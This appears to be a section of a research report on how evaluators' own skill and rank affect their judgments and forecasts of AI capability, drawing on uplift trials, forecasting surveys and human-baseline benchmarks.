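The interviews show that the writers had a motive to judge AI harshly, but not that the motive affected their choices, which they had made weeks earlier. The researchers had selected pairs in which AI had won and asked the writers directly how the discovery affected their sense of themselves, so strong reactions were unsurprising.

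The blind choices are better evidence. Writers who wanted to pick the person still chose the fine-tuned AI in most pairs, so professional pride did not stop them from preferring AI prose when they could not identify it. Labels do seem to matter. In one of the datasets Marco and colleagues used, business students rated AI synopses lower when they knew AI had written them. These students had no literary careers to protect, so people can be biased against labelled AI work even when it doesn't threaten their profession. But human synopses falsely labelled as AI received higher ratings, so the AI label did not always lower ratings.

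Blind judging removes the label, but judges may still recognise the author from the text. An AI-detection program identified 97% of the prompted passages in the larger study as AI-generated, but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The odds that trained readers would judge a prompted passage better written were about 7 times lower at the top of the program's detection scale than at the bottom. General readers showed no such aversion.

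Trained readers may have disliked the features that made the passages recognisable as AI writing, such as clichés, which would be an ordinary judgment of quality. Or they may have recognised the passages as AI writing and marked them down for that reason. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that measurable features of style, mainly clichés, account for about 16% of the link between detectability and trained readers' preferences. The rest could reflect faults the study did not measure, or prejudice against AI. Fine-tuning made the passages both less clichéd and harder to recognise, so the experts' change of mind is not evidence of which effect mattered more.

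The 28 writers may also have been less hostile to AI than writers in general, because others refused to work with the team once they learned that it did AI research. A more hostile group might have judged the recognisable passages even more harshly.

To separate prejudice from taste, researchers could ask judges to guess after each choice whether a human or AI wrote the passages, and include human passages that contain stock AI phrases. If trained readers rejected these passages only when they guessed that AI had written them, prejudice would be the likelier explanation. If they rejected them whatever they guessed, the reason would be dislike of the phrases. Skilled amateurs would be a useful comparison group, since they could judge prose as well as the professionals but would have no income from writing to protect.

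## How the tester's skill changes what an AI system delivers

The judges of fiction all read finished passages, but someone who tests an AI system in conversation helps produce the work they judge. Two testers with identical standards can therefore report different results. The tester decides what to tell the system, how often to try, and what to do with an answer that is partly right. The tester's ability also determines how much the answer improves on what they could have done alone.

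Modest differences in how testers use a system add up to a large difference in what they get from it. Suppose a system solves a problem in 40% of attempts when the tester describes it fully, and in 20% when the description leaves something out. A skilled tester describes it fully, makes five attempts and recognises a correct answer 90% of the time. A beginner leaves something out, makes two attempts and recognises a correct answer 60% of the time. If attempts are independent, the skilled tester ends up with a solution 83% of the time, (1 − 0.6^5) × 0.9, and the beginner 22% of the time, (1 − 0.8^2) × 0.6. A beginner who matched the skilled tester in only one of these respects would end up with a solution at most 40% of the time.

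### From the question to the answer

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much performance people lose at each stage. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios about a patient at home and asked which medical conditions might be responsible. Some participants consulted one of three AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), all now well out of date. The others used whatever sources they normally would, mostly internet searches.

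The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the whole scenario, but in only about 69% of conversations with participants. Participants included a relevant condition in their final answers less than 34.5% of the time. The rate therefore fell by about 26 percentage points when participants described the problem and by another 34 when they used the reply. The group without AI did better, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

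In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those 16 the participant added more later. Participants were also poor at recognizing which of the models' suggestions were correct. Only 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, and participants' final lists were 38.7% correct, little better than picking from the suggestions at random.

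No doctors took part as users, so the trial does not show that medical skill would have helped. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors with AI only marginally outperformed doctors without it, and both did worse than the AI alone. Knowing a field evidently does not guarantee that someone can get good answers from an AI. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people's "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others know, believe and want, predicted the quality of the AI responses they received, but their ability to solve problems alone did not. People with a strong theory of mind may be quicker to notice that the system lacks a fact they have taken for granted. If the finding holds more widely, a specialist's rank mainly helps them recognise and repair answers, and a beginner may be just as good at asking for them.

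Experts may also give up sooner than beginners, for a sensible reason. Suppose each attempt takes 15 minutes of prompting and checking, and succeeds with probability *p*. Trying until the system succeeds takes 15/*p* minutes on average. An expert who could do the task alone in an hour saves time only if *p* is above 25%, while a beginner who would need eight hours saves time if *p* is above about 3%. With a system that succeeds 20% of the time, the expert should do the task alone and the beginner should keep trying. The expert may then report that AI can't do the task, although the beginner gets it done with the same system. (This assumes that failures don't make later success less likely. In practice, several failures in a row often mean that the system will never succeed.)

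### What the tester has left to gain

Uplift is how much a person's results improve when they use an AI system. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. Uplift can be zero or negative. A simple rule shows why it should depend on the person's rank in the skill.

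Suppose a user's result is the better of their own work and the AI's, and the AI performs 1.5 SD above the average user.

| User's percentile | Own level | Level with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | −0.67 | 1.50 | 2.17 |
| 50th | 0.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 90th | 1.28 | 1.50 | 0.22 |
| 99th | 2.33 | 2.33 | 0.00 |

The average uplift across all users is 1.53 SD, but the top 7% gain nothing. If the AI improves from 1.5 to 2.0 SD above the mean, the median user gains another 0.5 SD and the user at the 99th percentile still gains nothing. A specialist who judges AI by what it adds to their own work will therefore see no progress until it overtakes them. They also lose time checking its work. If they spend 12 minutes reading and rejecting the AI's attempt at a task that takes them an hour, the task takes 20% longer.

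The rule fails when users can't tell which piece of work is better. A user at the 99th percentile who always accepted the AI's work would lose 0.83 SD. Weaker users can also lose if the AI gives a convincing but wrong answer. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT lowered scores on a mathematics task, particularly among low-ability participants, who struggled to spot its misleading answers.

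It also fails when the user and the AI are good at different things. Suppose a programming job is half design and half routine coding. An expert is at 3.00 SD for design and 1.66 for coding, an average of 2.33, and the AI is at 0.50 and 2.50, an average of 1.50. If the expert does the design and the AI does the coding, the result is 2.75, which is 0.42 SD better than the expert working alone, even though the AI is well below the expert overall.

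People and AI can complement each other even on a single decision, because they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) tested a similar arrangement, in which a person and an AI judge a case independently and a second person breaks ties. Showing people the AI's advice alone improved accuracy at every skill level. Independent judgments raised accuracy further, by 8 percentage points for low performers and, as the rule implies, by less for high performers (1.9 points).

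### Trials that sort people by prior skill

The early trials mostly fit the rule. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company that was introducing an assistant based on GPT-3, which suggested replies the agents could edit or ignore. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and those with two months' experience did as well as agents with over six months' experience who didn't have it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants GPT-4 for 18 realistic tasks. Their study appeared as a working paper in September 2023 and in a journal in March 2026, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026).

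Two newer studies allow similar comparisons. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report a trial from early 2024 in which Alibaba randomly assigned an AI assistant to about half of 5,940 customer-service agents. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people had to find the root cause of a problem, with or without AI.

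| Study | Measure | Effect for the less skilled | Effect for the more skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Issues resolved per hour | +30% | little change |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | Score on consulting tasks | +43% (below average) | +17% (above average) |
| Ni and colleagues | Customer rating, out of 5 | +0.81 (bottom fifth) | −0.28 (top fifth) |
| *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* | Found the root cause | +34.6 points (less educated) | +23.4 points (more educated) |

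The less skilled gained more in every row, but some of the contrasts are smaller than they look. The consultants' percentages compare people with their own earlier scores. A given improvement is a larger percentage of a low score, and regression to the mean would raise low scores even without AI. In the root-cause experiment, 64.7% of the more educated group succeeded without AI, compared with 49.5% of the less educated group, so the more educated had less room to improve. AI multiplied the odds of success by about 4.0 for the more educated and 5.4 for the less educated, so the gap is narrower in odds than in percentage points.

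The rule can explain why the best agents at Alibaba might not gain from AI, but not why their work got worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found a small decline in quality among the most skilled. Ni and colleagues suggest that AI disrupted how top agents worked. These agents used AI in only 18% of chats, compared with 39% for the bottom fifth, but using it led them to spend more time on other customers' chats and to reply 9% more slowly.

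Some of the pattern at Alibaba may not be due to AI. In the top fifth, the average rating of agents with AI fell by 0.16, from 4.01 to 3.85. If AI lowered ratings by 0.28, the ratings of similar agents without it must have risen by about 0.12. That would be odd, because regression to the mean should have pulled their ratings down. The researchers' averaging method might explain the mismatch, but regression may have exaggerated AI's effects on both the top and bottom agents. Even the top fifth were not veterans, since all the agents had less than a year's experience.

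AI can also help more skilled people more than less skilled ones. In *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026), 318 university students studied with or without AI and took an exam. Those with stronger prior knowledge tended to question the AI more and to benefit more from it. The exam measured what students had learned, whereas the workplace trials measured what people produced while using AI. A student has to understand an explanation to learn from it, but a customer-service agent can send a good suggested reply without understanding it.

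### Experienced developers who overrated AI's help

Unlike most customer-service agents and consultants, the software developers in a 2025 METR trial were near the top of a scarce skill. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects, to which they had contributed for five years on average. The researchers randomly decided whether the developers could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, the leading tools of early 2025.

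For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected before the trial to need 76 minutes with AI. Afterward, they believed they had taken 80 minutes, but they had actually taken 119 (95% confidence interval 102 to 139).

The better-of-two rule explains part of this slowdown. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and after a rejection they either tried again or gave up. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI-generated code. They also appeared to slow down more on tasks where they considered themselves expert. One said of a specialised part of a project they maintained that "there is no way agent mode can do better than me".

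But the developers were free to ignore the AI, so if they had judged its help accurately, they should have lost little or no time. Becker and colleagues suggest that the developers overused it because they thought it was helping. Even after using it for the whole trial, the developers overestimated its benefit by about 40 percentage points, which counts against the simple view that experts underrate AI.

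Someone can have a low opinion of AI's code and still overestimate how much time it saves. Correcting a draft may feel easier than starting from an empty file, and some developers said that working with AI took less effort. The trial tested only their beliefs about time, so it doesn't show whether they underrated the AI's programming skill.

Better elicitation might have produced a different result. The developers had the models generate little text compared with methods that run a model many times on the same problem, and Becker and colleagues consider the effect unclear. Inexperience with the Cursor editor did not seem to be the main obstacle, since developers who had used it before slowed down by a similar amount. In preliminary tests, AI agents working alone often got the core of such tasks right but left out documentation or tests, so a less demanding tester could have counted those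 attempts as successes.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten developers from the original group took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

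A trial can miss much of AI's benefit if developers withhold tasks that AI would speed up. If all tasks are equally long and AI halves the time for 40% of them without affecting the rest, it saves 20% overall. If developers withhold half of the tasks that AI would speed up, the measured saving is only 12.5%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis, supports this concern. It estimates a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers may therefore have some idea of which tasks AI helps with, even if they misjudge how much.

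People's own reports remain much more favourable than the trials. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Part of the gap between speed and value is reasonable, because AI lets people do quick extra jobs that are not worth much. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR tentatively suggests this is because its staff knew how far earlier estimates had exceeded the measurements, although they may have overcorrected or had different work. If METR is right, seeing such estimates fail may correct an evaluator's judgment more than a higher rank in programming would.

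### Novices who did worse than the AI alone

A user much less skilled than an AI would match it if they accepted its work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, AI greatly improved novices' scores, but on several tests the novices using it still scored lower than the AI alone.

| Test | Novices with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
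| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) |

On the molecular biology test, novices with AI scored about half as much as the AI alone, and less than the 32.5% that experts scored without AI. On the pathogen test, novices with AI matched the average model and beat the experts' 31.0%. They did better than the AI alone on Humanity's Last Exam, but a few participants found questions from that exam online, so their lead is weak evidence that people added anything.

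The novices may have asked worse questions than the researchers did, or rejected good answers. Participants who deferred more to the AI tended to score higher, which gives some support to the second explanation. Yet 83.1% tried to verify the AI's answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing different models. People who know little about a subject may check answers badly. The novices were also overconfident. When they said they were 100% sure, those with AI scored about 45% on average, and those without it scored about 35%.

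Testing an AI system with unskilled users can show what such people currently achieve with it. A company that plans to offer medical advice to the public needs that information, and the 94.9% that the models scored alone would badly mislead it. But the same test can't set an upper limit on the system's knowledge. A novice could nearly double the 25.3% on the molecular biology test by submitting the AI's answers unchanged, which takes no knowledge of biology. That shortcut isn't available in laboratory work like the Active Site trial, where novices had to carry out the instructions by hand.

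Researchers who compare systems through human users also have to keep the users comparable. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which researchers checked volunteers' coursework to confirm that they were not experts, then tried to balance experience with AI across three groups. Otherwise, a system could look better because its users were more practised. Even with balanced groups, every system will look weaker than it is if all the users are poor at elicitation. Running the AI alone on the same tasks, as the biology study did, gives some idea of how much capability the users fail to elicit.

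As a further check, researchers could have experts and novices each write requests, then run every request many times and give all the answers to both groups to judge and correct. If novices did well with answers to the experts' requests, their main weakness would be in stating the task. If they still did badly, it would be in recognising or repairing the answers. The study would probably need real novices, even though simulating them with AI would be cheaper. When Bean and colleagues used AI to simulate patients, the simulated patients got better results than the real participants and did not reproduce the variation among them.

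## Experts' forecasts of AI in their own field

To forecast when AI will reach some level of skill, an evaluator has to estimate that level (*L*), the skill AI has now (*s*) and how much it gains each year (*r*). The forecast wait is then (*L* − *s*)/*r* years. An evaluator's own rank can distort all three estimates.

If AI starts at the median of a field and gains 1 SD a year, it would overtake a median evaluator at once but take about three years to overtake one at the 99.9th percentile, who is 3.09 SD above the median. The table shows how often AI would beat each evaluator if every performance includes as much random noise as in the earlier comparison of evaluators' work with a system's.

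| Years from the start | AI's percentile | Wins against a median evaluator | Wins against an evaluator at the 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50th | 50% | 1% |
| 1 | 84th | 76% | 7% |
| 2 | 98th | 92% | 22% |
| 3 | 99.9th | 98% | 47% |

A top evaluator who asks only whether AI is better than they are will answer no for three years and see no progress. A top evaluator who counts AI's wins against them will see some progress but may misjudge its speed. AI's win rate rises by about 5.5 percentage points in the first year. If the evaluator expects the same gain every year, they will predict that AI needs almost eight more years to match them, when it needs about two.

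The median evaluator has the opposite problem. By the third year, AI already wins nearly every time, so it seems to have stopped improving.

The top evaluator would be right to say that AI will take three years to beat them, but wrong to treat AI's losses during those years as evidence that it isn't improving, or to give the same date to someone asking when AI will match an ordinary practitioner. These mistakes matter less when AI improves faster. At 0.1 SD a year, AI would overtake the two evaluators 31 years apart. If it improved by 3 SD a year, the gap would be about a year, and even a badly distorted forecast might be close to correct.

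### How long AI takes to cross the human range

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that all people occupy a narrow band on the scale of possible intelligence. He reasons that human brains differ far less from one another than from other animals' brains, so AI that matched a dull person would soon overtake Einstein. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* compares this argument with the history of AI progress in particular skills, and finds that AI usually took decades to get from poor human performance to the best.

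Chess ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2,800 for a world champion, and programs took roughly 40 years to climb from 1,300 to 2,800. If they had improved at a steady rate, the Elo formula implies that they would have won about 0.02% of the points against a 2,800-rated champion at the start, 1.3% after 20 years, and 10% after 30 years. A champion who judged the programs by playing them would have noticed little improvement for most of those 40 years.

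*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports that programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman level, which they reached in 2017. Progress looked much faster to professional players. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) says Go programs went from never having beaten a professional in a fair game to beating a world champion in six months. Both descriptions are accurate, but a professional who started following programs only once they could win a fair game would have missed decades of progress.

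Board games may be unusual. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that AI took over 14 years to match an untrained person at sorting photographs into categories, but only three more to match a trained one. The comparison with chess is loose, because the gap in skill between an untrained and a trained person here is smaller than the gap between a beginner and a champion.

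The spread of human ability is also weak evidence of how hard it is to build a better machine. AI Impacts points out that breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but this doesn't mean the working machine is easy to design or improve. People might likewise differ greatly in skill because of many small defects, however hard the skill itself is to engineer. An evaluator therefore needs measurements of how fast AI is improving in the particular field, and until recently most fields had none.

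### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes one of the few tests that compare AI directly with experts in their own specialities. SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent pandemics, collected 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Virologists wrote the questions, other experts reviewed them, and the team removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web.

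Each virologist in the human baseline answered questions from the areas they considered their strongest. People should be most likely to outperform AI in such areas, but the virologists averaged only 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and outperformed 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered.

The first model to beat the median virologist on the test came out in February 2024. A model from that October scored at the 75th percentile, and o3 reached the 94th in April 2025. If virologists' scores follow a normal curve, AI gained about 1.3 standard deviations a year over this period. This figure is rough because each virologist answered only part of the test, so luck accounts for some of the spread in their scores.

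For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated, among other things, when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on a virology test. Most expected this only after 2030. The Institute and SecureBio later found that o3 could already match such a team in April 2025, within months of the survey.

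An error of more than five years probably needs more than one mistake. Suppose that the best team stood 2 SD above the average virologist, and that AI stood at 1.5 and was gaining 1.3 a year. The true wait would be about five months. A forecaster who placed AI level with the average virologist would expect a wait of a year and a half. If the same forecaster also thought that AI gained only 0.3 SD a year, the forecast would stretch to nearly seven years. (The starting positions here are invented.)

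Forecasters may also have overestimated human experts. Someone who assumed that virologists correctly answer most questions in their own speciality would have thought AI had much further to go to match them. SecureBio itself had expected virologists to be better at identifying the answer their colleagues agreed on. A forecaster with perfect knowledge of AI could still make this mistake about people.

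The error mattered because the same experts expected a human-caused epidemic to become more likely once AI matched the top team. Their median estimate of the annual risk of such an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths rose from 0.3% to 1.5% on that assumption. Most of them thought AI was years away from matching the team, when it was about to do so. They may have overestimated how much this would raise the risk, since o3 was among the models that made no significant difference to beginners in the laboratory trial.

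### Forecasters with no rank in virology

The virology forecasts are weak evidence that specialists underrate AI because of their own skill. The Institute recruited its experts from leading molecular biology laboratories, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks, and did not measure how good they were at virology. A quarter had expertise in biosecurity but not in laboratory biology. The 22 generalists, invited for their success in geopolitical forecasting, made much the same error as the experts, and their own standing in virology is unlikely to explain it.

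A simpler explanation is that the experts did not know what current models could do. After the test, SecureBio asked some of the virologists who took part whether they used AI models in their work, and all said no. Almost all thought that a model as good as they were would make them much more productive. If they had never tried a model on their own problems, they could not have judged it by comparing its answers with theirs. They also could not have looked up how models compared with virologists, because nobody published a measurement until more than a year after AI passed the median virologist.

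Specialists don't all err in the same direction either. In a study by Parry and colleagues, virologists overestimated how well beginners would do in the laboratory with AI.

Researchers could separate the effect of rank from that of ignorance about AI's performance by having virologists take the test and then forecast when AI will reach a fixed score. Before forecasting, a random half would see how current and earlier models had scored. If ignorance causes late forecasts, this information should correct most of the error. If virologists with higher scores still gave later dates after seeing it, their rank would be a more likely cause.

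The generalists did even worse on AI in an older tournament. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 domain experts and superforecasters about several threats to humanity, including AI. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with what happened by 2025. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to the results AI achieved in the International Mathematical Olympiad and on benchmarks for competition mathematics (MATH), questions from many academic subjects (MMLU) and reading long texts (QuALITY).

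| AI result | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters predicted less of it on every question. If expertise were the main reason people underrate AI, the superforecasters, who are generalists, should have come closer. However, the four results are not independent, because the rapid improvement of language models caused all of them. A forecaster who failed to foresee that improvement would be wrong on all four questions.

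General caution could explain the superforecasters' figures. On many of the tournament's questions little changed, and individual forecasters did no better than a rule that predicted no change. Caution helps on such questions but makes forecasts about AI less accurate. It also helped on climate technology, where progress was slower than expected. Superforecasters predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, and domain experts predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all the questions whose answers were known, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

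### Optimism among AI researchers

Forecasts by people who build AI may be biased in the opposite direction. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who expect fast AI progress are more likely to enter the field, and that the most optimistic go on to work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. If so, a survey of people in the field would give earlier dates than a survey of equally well-informed people chosen at random.

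In a collection of past predictions, the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI to arrive about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside that specialty did. AI researchers in turn gave earlier dates than other people, though that comparison rests on small and ambiguous samples. AI Impacts acknowledges that groups with earlier dates might know more. The gaps between groups don't show which group was right, so they can't confirm or rule this out.

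Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares two surveys in which researchers who had published at leading AI conferences predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a school essay or winning at poker. The 2016 forecasts showed no consistent bias toward early or late dates. By 2023, they had proved too early on six milestones and too late on six.

The forecasts in the 2022 survey were much worse. AI reached nine of the 32 milestones before the dates the researchers gave. None came late, but none could have yet, because every date was 2024 or later and Alexander was writing in 2023. If the researchers' probabilities had been sound, only about three milestones should have arrived that early. For eight of the nine, they had put the chance of such an early success below 10%.

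AI had already reached some of the milestones before the survey began. In 2022, the researchers expected AI to play poker well enough to win the World Series in 2027, although a program had reached that standard in 2019. Three months after the survey, ChatGPT met five more milestones that the researchers had thought were four to ten years away. Evidently, people who worked in AI every day did not know what it could do outside their own part of the field, and it is hard to attribute that to their rank in poker or essay writing.

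AI researchers might still be selected for optimism. They can expect more progress than other people but still expect too little, as the domain experts did in the 2022 tournament. Alexander suggests that many respondents choose a waiting time that sounds reasonable for an easy, medium or hard problem, regardless of the year in which they are asked. The typical predicted date moved back by three years in the six years between the two surveys.

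Such answers also depend heavily on wording. In the 2016 survey, the median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061. When the survey asked about automating every occupation, which meant much the same thing, the median was 2138. This 77-year gap is far larger than the two decades between AGI researchers and their colleagues. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the 2061 median had moved to 2047 in a 2023 survey, but leaves open whether researchers were responding to real progress or still placing AGI the usual 15 to 25 years away.

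### The expert panels of 2025 and 2026

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports the first three rounds, which included 339 experts. The researchers compared computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists on every question where one answer clearly meant more AI progress than another. Of 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about 20. The groups may therefore differ slightly, but profession explains little of the disagreement.

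The result is evidence against a large optimistic bias among people in the AI industry. Staff at the leading companies could still have this bias, because only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for one of five leading companies, according to *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute's summary for general readers. Those companies' leaders were much more optimistic than the panel, and several expected human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.

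Profession is also a poor measure of rank in a skill. A computer scientist who forecasts drug sales is not judging a skill of their own, and Murphy and colleagues did not measure how good any panellist was at the tasks. The public had the least expertise and usually predicted less progress than the experts. This doesn't fit the idea that low rank makes people expect more of AI, although the public probably also knew less about AI.

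Individual explanations sometimes reveal the standard behind a forecast. The panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems of which people had solved one. A mathematician who thought this unlikely wrote that AI could get new results, but that "these results would be very easy for top working mathematicians". This compares AI with the highest-ranked people in the field and obscures how few people could have obtained the same results. But the mathematician's main argument was that AI merely matched patterns and lacked deep creativity, which someone of any rank could believe.

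The median expert gave a 10% chance of success by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and the superforecasters and the public gave similar figures. MoveTheNeedle.news reported that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. One success does not show that the forecast was wrong, since events with a 10% chance do happen. Mathematicians' standards cannot explain the low figure, because economists and members of the public gave similar ones.

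Experts underestimated AI again in later rounds. At the end of 2025, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2030 the best AI system would solve 33% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, the programming benchmark on which o4-mini-high had solved no hard problems. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant five problems out of 15. With so few problems, the 95% interval is roughly 12% to 62%, but even the lower end is close to the 14% that the median expert expected for 2026.

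By spring 2026, superforecasters were no longer more cautious than experts on every question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Since the previous summer, superforecasters had also raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by about twice as much as experts had. If caution explains their earlier forecasts, it was a starting assumption they could revise.

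### Superforecasters on forecasting

Forecasting offers the closest thing to a direct test of rank, because superforecasters are by definition near the top of that skill. The Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI with predictions that superforecasters made in 2024. In February 2026, the panel estimated when AI would beat them. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. The highest-ranked group gave the earliest date, the opposite of what a self-protective bias would produce.

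Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to calling superforecasters optimistic about AI. Many of those who gave early dates for an AI win also argued that it would mean little, because the human scores were from 2024 and many questions rewarded access to data more than judgment. These criticisms are reasonable, and they also show that a skilled group can forecast a test result accurately and still dispute that it shows equal skill. A survey that asks only for dates may therefore miss part of the effect of rank.

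In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The systems had not clearly outperformed the superforecasters, so the panel's dates for when AI would do so could still prove right. The Institute warned that the comparison with 2024 forecasts grew less reliable over time, and planned to collect new forecasts that autumn. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed the finding, partly because some questions meant to test judgment about events could be answered from databases.

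A simple extrapolation had predicted the timing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported in October 2025 that the best model had an error score of 0.101, against the superforecasters' 0.081, and that models were improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate, it projected parity in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. Unlike the virologists, superforecasters had a public leaderboard that showed how good AI was at their own skill and how fast it was improving, so those who followed it had less need to judge AI by whether it had beaten them yet.

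## Choosing the people an AI system is compared with

A human baseline is the measured performance of a specified group of people on the same test that an AI system takes. It means evaluators don't have to use their own ability as the standard. If experts in a study scored 70% and a system scored 75%, a specialist and a beginner will agree about which did better. ForecastBench's organisers could compare AI with superforecasters because they had collected predictions from both.

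How an AI system compares with people depends on which people are chosen. In 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research organisation, collected published human scores on many benchmarks. For GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it lists two scores for PhD-level experts. The group tested by the benchmark's makers scored 81.2%, and a group recruited by OpenAI scored 69.7%. A system that scored 75% would beat one group of experts and lose to the other. A system that scored 50% would lose to both but would more than double the 21.9% scored by people who had or were studying for PhDs in other subjects, so a journalist could call either system "PhD-level".

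Evaluators who measure a human baseline have to decide who takes part, how to find them, what to pay them, how long they get and which tools they may use. They also have to choose which figure to report, such as the median, a top percentile, the best attempt, or a combined score that counts a problem as solved if anyone solved it. Readers often can't find out what the evaluators decided. *HumanVQA* (2026) describes an audit of 101 benchmarks for AI models that interpret images. Of these, 49 had a human baseline, but only one stated a time limit for the participants.

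### Several human scores for one competition

Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* shows how much the reported figure matters. FrontierMath is a benchmark of original mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI, which held a human competition at MIT in 2025. About 40 exceptional undergraduates and subject experts formed eight teams. Each team had 4.5 hours to solve 23 problems, with internet access but no generative AI. The top three teams won prizes of $400 to $1,000, and other participants received $150 each.

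| Competitor | Problems solved, out of 23 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | about 4.4 | 19% |
| OpenAI's o4-mini-medium | 5 | 22% |
| Strongest teams | 6 | 26% |
| All eight teams combined | 8 | 35% |

The model beat the average team, but not the strongest teams or the teams' combined answers. The combined score gives people eight attempts at each problem and the model only one. The human score of ten out of ten in First Proof's June test was also a combined score. But the average slightly understates human ability, because no team had an expert in all four of the advanced subjects. Epoch AI therefore put human performance on these problems at around 20% to 30%, a range that includes the model's score.

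It would be fairer to give the model eight attempts as well. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that a later model, GPT-5, scored 29% on a single run and 43% when a success on any of eight runs counted. That is a smaller relative gain than the teams made by combining their answers, perhaps because eight runs of one model share gaps in knowledge that eight different teams would not. The comparison is loose because the problems were different.

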